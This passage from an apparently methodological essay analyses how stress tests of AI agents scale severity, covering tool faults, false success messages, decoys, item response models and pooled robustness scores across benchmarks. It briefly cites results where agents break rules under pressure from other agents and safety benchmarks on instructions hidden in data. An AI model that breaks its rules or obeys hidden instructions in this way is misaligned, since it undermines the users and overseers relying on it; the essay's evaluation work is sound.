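The argument also can't support each measure separately. If only the false-fact ladder worked, the other three would still all point the right way by chance one time in eight. The private-information ladder therefore needs its own evidence, and its interval doesn't settle whether it works.

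The second prediction, that a ladder should move its own measure more than the others, remains untested. Mazumder and colleagues write that the other measures stayed stable, but they report only 600 scores for this experiment. Four ladders with three levels each and 50 tasks per level would produce 600 scores if each task were scored once. Scoring every task on all four measures would produce 2,400. Without the other scores, we can't rule out that stronger pressure from other agents also makes the agent accept more false facts, in which case the "pressure" ladder would partly measure general compliance.

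The ladder that increases separation between agents may also reflect the team's structure more than the model's behavior. When agents are more separated, a marked string has fewer routes to the end of the team, however carefully each agent passes it on. A tester could check this by replacing the agents with a simple program that forwards everything it receives, because any remaining loss would come from the connections.

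The results might not carry over to stronger models either. Llama broke its rules in 10.1% of turns in the main runs, and Qwen-3.5-35B in 0.9%. A model that almost never breaks a rule may show no difference between severity levels until the pressure is much higher than this ladder's top level.

### Light, medium and heavy tool faults

Zheng and colleagues built ToolRobustBench with light, medium and heavy versions of every kind of intervention. Before any model runs, a program adds up strength scores for the edits in each version and stops the build unless the totals rise from light to medium to heavy. The designers chose the strength scores, so this check ensures that the levels follow their judgement but doesn't test whether the heavier versions are harder for models.

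On average it did. Seven models succeeded on 97.9% of clean calls, 86.9% with light interventions, 72.4% with medium ones and 49.1% with heavy ones. Averaging the published results over the models gives these success rates for each family:

| What the tester changes | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| The user's request | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
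| The tool's output | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |
| The state of the running tool | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |

Success falls with each increase in severity level in every family, but the same level name doesn't mean the same difficulty across families. All seven models did worse with light changes to a tool's output than with heavy changes to its name or description. A benchmark that compared families using only their "light" versions would mostly measure how the designers had set the levels.

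A higher severity level can also be easier than a lower one within the same family. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 43.1% of medium changes to the tool's running state and 55.6% of heavy ones. Zheng and colleagues explain that a heavy fault can be more explicit and so easier to identify. A tool that reports an outage may be easier to handle than one that returns a mixture of old and new fragments.

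More worryingly, difficulty can rise with severity because many cases at the top level can't be solved. One kind of output change removes some of the evidence the agent needs from the tool's response. A human annotator judged that the clean answer could still be recovered, at least partly, in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy cases. Only one of the benchmark's 48 heavy cases was solved by any model.

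Zheng and colleagues argue that these failures don't come from systematically impossible tasks, because the answer was at least partly recoverable in 68.3% of the audited cases. At the highest severity level, however, the annotator could recover nothing in 13 of 20 cases. In such cases, a model that admits it can't find the answer fails along with one that invents a number. This doesn't explain most of the low score for heavy output changes, because leaving out this kind of change would raise the average only from 21.6% to about 28%. A tester should still repeat the admission checks at every level, because a variant that is fair at low strength may be unfair at high strength.

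Heavy versions also often combine several edits, and a second edit may make a different demand on the agent. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of families directly. With heavy interventions, models succeeded on 20.0% of the combined cases, compared with 29.2% for the harder member of each pair alone. They describe this as a sign of negative interaction, where the two do extra damage together.

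Even if the two members of a pair caused failures independently, we would expect a lower score than with the harder member alone, because the agent has to survive both. The harder member's success rate was 29.2% and the average for the two was 50.7%, so the easier member's rate was about 72.2%. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected 21.1%, very close to the observed 20.0%. For medium interventions, the same calculation gives about 55%, against an observed 44.8%, so combining them may cause some extra failures. These estimates are rough because they multiply averages over many pairs and models.

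### False successes and decoys in BreakingWeb

Yin and colleagues tested two ladders on websites and got different results. In the first, they varied how many of the agent's initial attempts to save something produced a false success message, from none to three. The pass rate fell with each additional false message for all three agents. By chance alone, one agent's pass rates for one, two and three false messages would decrease in that order one time in six, and all three agents' pass rates would do so far less often.

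Suppose the task requires one save. An agent that never checks its work fails when the first save is fake, so further fakes don't affect it. Only an agent that checks and saves again will encounter the second fake. On this curve, the step from no fake saves to one therefore tests whether the agent checks, while later steps test whether it keeps checking and has enough actions left to do so. If the task requires several saves, extra fakes also leave more changes missing. The first step is therefore the most useful for measuring verification.

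In the second ladder, Yin and colleagues increased the number of decoys, but the pass rate did not fall steadily. They explain that extra decoys change the page's layout and sorting and can change which item appears first. An agent that tends to pick the first result may pass with five decoys and fail with two, depending on where the right item lands. They therefore sensibly don't claim a dose-response effect for decoys, the largest family in their catalogue. A better ladder would keep the right item and the existing decoys in place and add new decoys below them.

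The rough calculation for ToolRobustBench and Yin and colleagues' inconclusive test of decoys combined with false successes give little reason to assume that stacked interventions do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. But stacking still makes the result harder to interpret. If level 3 adds a false success to level 2's decoys, the drop in performance between them measures the effect of adding the false success rather than the effect of more severe decoys.

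### Matching families by difficulty

No measure of the text puts families on a common scale, so a tester could instead match doses by their effect on a reference group of people or agents. The tester would run the group on several doses of each family, choose the dose from each that lowers the group's performance by the same amount, and then use those doses to test other agents.

In this invented example, the airline agent faces repeated timeouts or several outdated policy documents. The figures are losses in percentage points.

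| Intervention | Reference group | Agent under test |
|---|---|---|
| One timeout | 4 | 6 |
| Two timeouts | 10 | 12 |
| Three timeouts | 19 | 22 |
| One outdated policy | 10 | 25 |
| Two outdated policies | 22 | 38 |
| Three outdated policies | 35 | 50 |

The agent loses 12 points with two timeouts and 38 with two outdated policies, a gap of 26. But the reference group also finds two outdated policies harder than two timeouts. The group loses 10 points with either one outdated policy or two timeouts. At those levels, the agent loses 25 points with the outdated policy and 12 with the timeouts, which halves the gap to 13. Compared with the reference group, the agent is still weaker on outdated policies.

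For this comparison, the reference group and the agent should start from similar clean scores, because a loss of 10 points means something different at 95% than at 30%. The chosen doses must also still test the same property, so a tester can't make a family harder by removing the answer. Some families may have no dose that produces the right loss. If a single false success lowers the group's score by 30 points and the right loss is smaller, the tester needs another way to weaken the intervention, such as a visible clue on the page.

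Matching also takes many runs. Suppose the group loses 10 points because 16% of tasks change from pass to fail and 6% change the other way. Estimating that loss to within 3 points takes about 900 task pairs for that one dose, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 320. The tester should also run the reference group again at the chosen doses, preferably on new tasks, because a dose that happened to cause exactly a 10-point loss the first time will often cause a different loss the second.

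The most serious problem is circularity. Suppose that almost no agent in the reference group checks whether its changes took effect, and that this is true of current agents generally. The tester will weaken the false success messages until the group loses only 10 points, as it does with timeouts. The group then looks equally good at verification and fault recovery only because the tester chose severity levels that made the losses equal. Results from a test matched this way can show that one agent is unusually weak at verification, but not that agents in general are weak at it.

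Matching difficulty with a human reference group avoids erasing weaknesses that agents share, but the match then depends on people's own strengths and weaknesses. In Yin and colleagues' small study, people lost most on tasks with decoys and nothing on repeat attempts at backtracking tasks. Matching the families on these results would mean weakening the decoys and making backtracking harder, and agents would then look relatively worse at backtracking. That's reasonable if the question is where agents fall short of people, but it doesn't show that the two families are equally hard for an agent, which receives different information from the same page. If people lose points because the grader rejects a correct answer, matching also treats the grader's mistake as difficulty.

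If a tester matches intervention families by adjusting each one until scores drop by 10 points, the drop shows only that the adjustment worked, so it can't count as evidence that the families are valid tests. With statistical models that estimate severity and weakness together, testers don't have to adjust each severity level by hand, but they still need some outside reason to treat the families as comparable.

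Matching on effort as well as success could help when nearly everyone passes. Yin and colleagues define a measure of the extra time a task takes people under intervention:

extra effort = log(time under intervention) − log(clean time)

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 to 20 seconds counts the same as going from 30 to 60. For agents, a tester could count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, instead of seconds. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average in successful runs under AgentPerturb's interventions, though Xu and colleagues found that the median hardly changed. A few very long runs caused most of the increase, so of two families with the same average increase in tokens, one could make every task slightly harder while the other makes a few tasks much harder.

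## Comparing scores across families

Testers who compare two agents on one family, such as timeouts, have to choose a scale and check that the variants work the same way for both agents. If they compare one agent's results on two families, such as timeouts and outdated policies, they also have to show that the families are comparably severe. Testers who rank agents by a single pooled score have to do all of this and justify the weight they give each family.

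### Two agents on one family

Suppose timeouts lower agent A's success rate from 90% to 70% and agent B's from 40% to 28%. Besides points and relative degradation, a tester can measure the loss in *log-odds*. For a success rate p, the log-odds are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| | Clean | Intervention | Loss in points | Relative degradation | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 70% | 20 | 22% | 1.35 |
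| Agent B | 40% | 28% | 12 | 30% | 0.54 |

A loses more in points and log-odds, but B loses more relative to its starting score. Log-odds make A look much worse because they count failures as well as successes. A's failures triple, from 10% to 30%, while B's rise by only a fifth, from 60% to 72%.

The same reversal occurs in real results. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to the tools in τ²-Bench. Scores fell from 87% to 56% for Qwen3-Max with reasoning and from 53% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen's drop was larger in percentage points (31 against 25) and log-odds (1.66 against 1.06), but GPT-3.5's was larger relative to its original score (47% against 36%).

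The right scale depends on how the intervention causes failures. If a timeout ruins a fixed share of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, two equally robust agents will have the same relative degradation. If it makes every task harder by the same amount, they will have the same loss in log-odds. To check which assumption fits, a tester can use a separate set of clean runs to sort the tasks into easy and hard, then see which measure differs less between the two groups.

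An airline choosing between the agents may not need any of these measures, because even with timeouts, A completes 70 of 100 refunds and B completes 28.

### Variants that work differently for different agents

Comparing two agents also means assuming that each variant makes the same demand on both. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*. A test has it if people of equal ability have the same chance of passing each item, whichever group they belong to. If their chances on an item differ by group, that item shows *differential item functioning*.

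When a shopping site shows a false "Saved" message, an agent that works from screenshots may see that the number on the cart icon hasn't changed, while an agent that gets only the page's text may have to open the cart to find the error. If the first agent passes more often, it may just have had an easier test.

*Item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes this idea precise. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, use three of these models. The simplest gives each model i an ability θ and each question j a difficulty b:

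P(i answers j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. The second model adds a number for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The third also adds a minimum chance of success, c, which even a very weak model has:

P(i answers j correctly) = cⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) × σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

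Dhar and colleagues gave about 100 open language models the same school mathematics questions in 11 languages and the same multiple-choice exam questions in seven, to see whether translation changed how hard each question was. A question can become harder in Swahili because the models are weaker in Swahili, which affects every question, or because that question's translation is confusing.

To separate the two, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors. They aligned each language's difficulty scale with the English one on these questions, then tested whether the other questions differed in difficulty from their English versions. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the exam questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. For these questions, the difference changed the chance of a correct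 answer by about 38 percentage points.

Two sets of scores can therefore look comparable on average even when many individual items behave differently. The same could happen to a timeout family when a tester switches to a different kind of agent software. Few stress tests include enough agents for the same analysis. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested only ten models. But a tester with two agents could run both 20 times on each variant and look for variants where the gap between them differs from the gap on the rest of the family. Reading the traces might then show whether one agent received a clue that the other didn't.

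The method can't detect a change that also affects the anchors. If every translation had become harder by the same amount, the alignment would remove the change and treat it as part of the language's overall difficulty. Intervention families have the same problem.

### Two families for one agent

If a tester applies two families to the same clean tasks, an agent's clean score is the same for both, so the family with the lower intervention score causes the larger loss on every scale. Both Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use this design. In BreakingWeb, each family has its own tasks, so the clean scores differ and the largest possible drop is smaller for some families.

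An agent can't lose points on a task it already fails. This limit is called a *floor effect*. On Toolathlon, for example, Qwen3.8-Max solved three of the 25 clean tasks, so no family could lower its score by more than 12 points, and a single task might separate a moderately harmful family from a severely harmful one.

The floor isn't always zero. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a finding that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original tau-bench, presumably because the correct outcome in the tasks it passes is to leave the database unchanged. If an agent that normally passes 70% of the airline tasks stopped working altogether, its score would fall by only about 32 percentage points. The minimum chance of passing, c, in the third item response model describes this kind of floor.

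Agents' scores dropped by only 0.02 on BreakingWeb's exploration tasks, and a floor effect can't explain most of why the drop was so small. Agents had their lowest clean scores on these tasks, but they could still have lost 0.53, about two-thirds of what they could have lost in the highest-scoring group. The actual drop was less than 4% of that 0.53.

Under intervention, agents failed 33.7% of the exploration tasks they had solved in the clean run. If they had originally solved 45 of 100 tasks, they would have lost about 15. But the average score fell by only about two points, so unless partial credit made up the difference, they would also have had to pass about 13 tasks they had failed in the clean run. Losses and gains this close in number look more like random variation than damage from the intervention.

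Even so, the small drop doesn't show that agents explore well. Nearly all the clean tasks in this group require exploration, because the designers usually chose a variant's target behaviour from the labels on its original task. An agent that explores badly fails both the clean task and its variant, which lowers its clean score but doesn't add to the paired drop. To measure exploration with a paired drop, a tester would need to start with clean tasks that don't require exploration, then hide the button in the variants.

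Tasks the agent almost always fails also provide less information about it. In the simplest item response model, a task's information is P(1 − P), where P is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the agent passes half the time and 0.0475 for one it passes 5% of the time, so five very hard tasks provide about as much information as one of medium difficulty.

### Severity or a shared weakness

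The same kind of model can describe intervention families. It needs two more terms, one for how severe family f is and one for how weak agent i is on that family in particular:

P(i passes task j under f) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ − sᶠ − wᵢᶠ)

In the clean run, both new terms are zero. The agent's loss in log-odds is therefore the same on every task:

loss = sᶠ + wᵢᶠ

Suppose three airline agents have these losses:

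| Family | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| False success messages | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

One explanation is that false success messages are more severe, with a severity of 1.8 compared with 0.6 for timeouts, and the three agents' weaknesses are −0.3, 0 and 0.3 in both families. Another is that both families have a severity of 0.6, but all three agents are bad at checking their work and have weaknesses of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 on false success messages. Both explanations predict the same results on every task.

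In general, a tester can add any number to a family's severity and subtract it from every agent's weakness to that family without changing any prediction. Running more tasks or more agents doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Analysts often get a definite answer by requiring the weaknesses within a family to average zero, but this counts any weakness that all the agents share as severity.

Some comparisons don't depend on this choice. Agent 3 loses 0.6 more than agent 1 on timeouts and 0.6 more on false success messages. Severity is the same for both agents within a family, so it cancels out. Agent 3 therefore has no special weakness on either family compared with agent 1. If the gap on false success messages were 1.5 instead, agent 3 would have a special weakness there, however severe the two families were.

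To say more than this, the tester needs evidence beyond these scores. One option is to give an agent the missing ability. The tester could modify the agent's software to reread every record after a change and show the result to the model, then repeat both the clean and the intervention runs. If agent 2's loss on false success messages falls from 1.8 to 0.4, most of the loss came from not rereading the record. The remaining 0.4 might come from the extra steps needed to save again. If the loss stays at 1.8, something else is making the agent fail, and calling the family a test of verification would be hard to defend.

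Matching families by their effect on a reference group is a weaker basis for comparing scores. The result depends on what people find easy if the group is human, and hides any weakness the reference agents share if it is made up of agents.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

A tester can also look for convergent and discriminant evidence by checking whether scores correlate more strongly between families said to test the same property than between families said to test different ones.

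The psychologists Campbell and Fiske pointed out in 1959 that scores can also correlate because the tests share a method. For example, two questionnaires may agree because some people tick "yes" to everything. Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

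For intervention families, the trait is the target property and the method is the mechanism. A tester might examine two properties of the airline agent, checking its work and asking for missing details, and test each one through a tool and through a message:

| | Through a tool | Through a message |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | The refund tool falsely reports success | A note from an earlier conversation falsely states that the refund went through |
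| Asking | A lookup returns two bookings and nothing shows which one she means | The customer doesn't say which booking she means |

If the families test what they are meant to, scores on the two checking families should correlate strongly with each other, and so should scores on the two asking families. If scores on the two tool families correlate most strongly, the scores may mainly reflect how the agent reads tool results.

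We can try this comparison on real data using AgentPerturb's correlations between families. These cover 75 combinations of model and task, and there are 25 tasks, so they come from three models.

| What the two families share | Pairs of families | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, such as the user's message | 12 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Type, such as missing information | 18 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
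| Neither | 36 | 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.51 |

Of the 66 individual correlations, 58 have intervals that exclude zero, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of substantial shared sensitivity. But even harmless interventions could produce correlations this large, because the analysis adjusts for the clean score, which comes from a single run and is therefore a poor measure of how hard the task is for the model.

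Suppose a model passes half of the tasks (the easy ones) 90% of the time and the other half (the hard ones) 10% of the time, and no intervention has any effect. Nine in ten of the tasks it passed in the clean run are easy. Under each family, it will usually pass the easy ones again and fail the hard ones. After adjusting for the clean result, two harmless families would still correlate at 0.39, which happens to be the average for pairs that share nothing. The real tasks won't divide this neatly, but the example shows that the overall level of the correlations is weak evidence of shared sensitivity.

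Families with the same target correlate 0.06 more strongly than families that share nothing, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.13. If the difference is real, a shared method explains it at least as well as a shared property. The three families that edit the user's message make their changes in the same place but call for different behaviour: asking about or finding a missing detail, ignoring irrelevant text, and working out what a misspelled name refers to.

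Xu and colleagues also made several of the families in the same way. On APEX-Agents, every context variant includes an invented earlier conversation, and every procedure variant adds text to the instruction. A model that is easily confused by extra text in one of these places could do badly on all three families that add text there.

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, targets are closer to methods, and types are somewhat closer to properties. The correlations within a type therefore give no convergent evidence that "handling missing information" or "handling false information" is a general ability. They aren't strong evidence against this either, because interventions of a single type can require different responses.

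Two additions would make the correlations easier to interpret. Running each family twice would show how strongly it correlates with itself, which is the highest correlation that could be expected between any two families. Adding a harmless edit to each target, such as an accurate invented conversation, would show how much of the correlation comes from the method. If the harmless conversation correlates with the three context families as strongly as they correlate with one another, those families probably share only the presence of a conversation.

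### Tool noise and user noise

In one of the clearest comparisons between families, Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are substantially more sensitive to noise from tools than from users. Their user noise includes vague requests, contradictory instructions, irrelevant details and changes of topic. Their tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete responses, false or misleading results and irrelevant output. They tested 25 model configurations, including some models with reasoning both on and off, and ran every task four times.

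Two of their benchmarks include both kinds of noise. One is τ²-Bench, and the other is VitaBench, which covers everyday services such as delivery. The averages over the 25 configurations are:

| Benchmark | Clean | Tool noise | User noise | Loss from tool noise | Loss from user noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 63.6% | 41.8% | 56.5% | 21.8 points | 7.2 points |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 31.8% | 33.5% | 9.6 points | 7.9 points |

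On τ²-Bench, tool noise lowered scores more than user noise did in every configuration. On VitaBench, the average difference was less than two points, and in 11 of the 25 configurations tool noise lowered scores no more than user noise did. The claim that all agents are more sensitive to tool noise therefore holds on τ²-Bench but not on VitaBench. Changing the scale wouldn't affect this, because both drops are measured from the same clean scores.

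Even on τ²-Bench, the result doesn't show that agents handle tool noise worse than user noise, because one kind may have been more severe. Wang and colleagues generated the noise with a language model, adjusting the model's instructions to harm a reference agent's performance (they give o3 as an example) as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the same instructions for all the agents, which makes comparisons between agents fairer but doesn't make the two kinds of noise equally severe. On τ²-Bench, o3 lost 13 points to tool noise and only 2 to user noise. It may handle confusing users well, or the process may never have produced severe enough user noise.

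Wang and colleagues argue that the gap arises because a model can use its knowledge of language to repair an unclear request, but can't work out the state of the world once its tools fail. This is plausible, but it is mostly about severity, since even a perfect agent will struggle if a failed tool is its only source of information. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the simulated user may be variable and hard to control, so some of the user noise may not have reached the agent as intended.

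Timing could explain part of the gap too. Wang and colleagues found that noise does the most damage in the middle of a task, and that user noise made the models most uncertain at the first step, while tool noise did so from the middle onwards. If user noise tended to arrive earlier, the comparison partly measures the effect of timing. A fairer test would introduce both kinds of noise at the same stage and check in the traces that both reached the agent. It would also need a reference point for severity, such as how well people do the same tasks with the same noise.

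### One pooled score

Many benchmarks average all their families into one robustness score, so which agent looks better can depend on the weights. On τ²-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning lost fewer points than Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking to tool noise (16 versus 23) but more to user noise (8 versus 2).

| Weights | Claude's pooled loss | Doubao's pooled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12.0 | 12.5 |
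| Three-quarters tool noise | 14.0 | 17.8 |
| Three-quarters user noise | 10.0 | 7.3 |

An airline that knows how often its tools fail and how often customers are unclear can weight the families to match. The pooled score then estimates how well each agent would do at that airline, if the variants resemble the real problems. Without this information, the weights usually come from how the designers built the benchmark. AgentPerturb gives its 12 families equal weight, and nearly a third of BreakingWeb's injections are decoys.

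A pooled score makes more sense as a measure of a general ability if agents rank similarly on its parts. Xu and colleagues report a rank correlation of only about 0.05 between their ten models' relative degradation on two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon, so the results don't support using an average over both to measure general robustness. But with ten models and one run per case, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

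Safety benchmarks have a similar problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, instructions hidden in data, and goals pursued in unacceptable ways. It compared the four rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which implies an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so these agreed slightly less than chance would predict. With only four benchmarks, this doesn't prove that they measure unrelated things, but it gives no support for averaging their results into one safety score.

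### Do validity losses multiply?

*Measurement Without Validity* argues that a benchmark score has a further problem, because errors at each stage of an evaluation compound. It divides an evaluation into three layers: generating the tasks, simulating the user or environment, and judging the result. Each layer gets a validity between 0 and 1, and the paper proposes the limit

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

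If the layers lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of it remains. The author, William Caban, describes the formula as a conceptual model rather than a proved theorem, and says it assumes the layers fail independently.

However, the product of the layers' validities isn't an upper limit, because problems in different layers may tend to affect the same tasks. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, of which 30 are badly designed, 20 have a faulty simulated user and 25 get the wrong grade. If these problems are independent, about 42 tasks will have none of them, which matches the product (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). If they overlap as much as possible, 70 will have none, and if they never overlap, only 25 will. The upper limit in this example is therefore 0.70, the validity of the weakest layer.

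Caban argues that the formula is too optimistic when one company's models write the tasks, play the user and grade the results, because their shared biases would make each layer look more valid than it is. That is a good reason to distrust the three estimates, but shared biases could also concentrate the errors in the same tasks, leaving more of the others sound.

The three validities also measure different things. The first measures how closely the tasks match an ideal set, the second how well results with simulated users agree with results with real ones, and the third how much graders agree. Multiplying them gives a number between 0 and 1, but it isn't clear what it is a share of.

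Caban doesn't calculate a total for any real benchmark. Three of the four benchmarks he examines use fixed programs as graders, so there is no agreement between graders to measure, and the fourth has no published comparison between its partly automated judge and people. For tau-bench, he gives a V₁ of 0.62, from the do-nothing agent on airline tasks, and a V₂ of 0.88, from simulated customers on retail tasks. Even the product of these two values wouldn't describe a single set of tasks.

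The argument is still a useful reminder to check every layer. When comparing families, though, the errors that matter most are those that affect one family more than another, because errors that affect both runs equally cancel in a paired drop. In AgentNoiseBench, user noise passes through a simulated customer, but tool noise doesn't. A poor simulator could therefore make agents look better at handling confusing users than they are, even if the rest of the benchmark worked perfectly.
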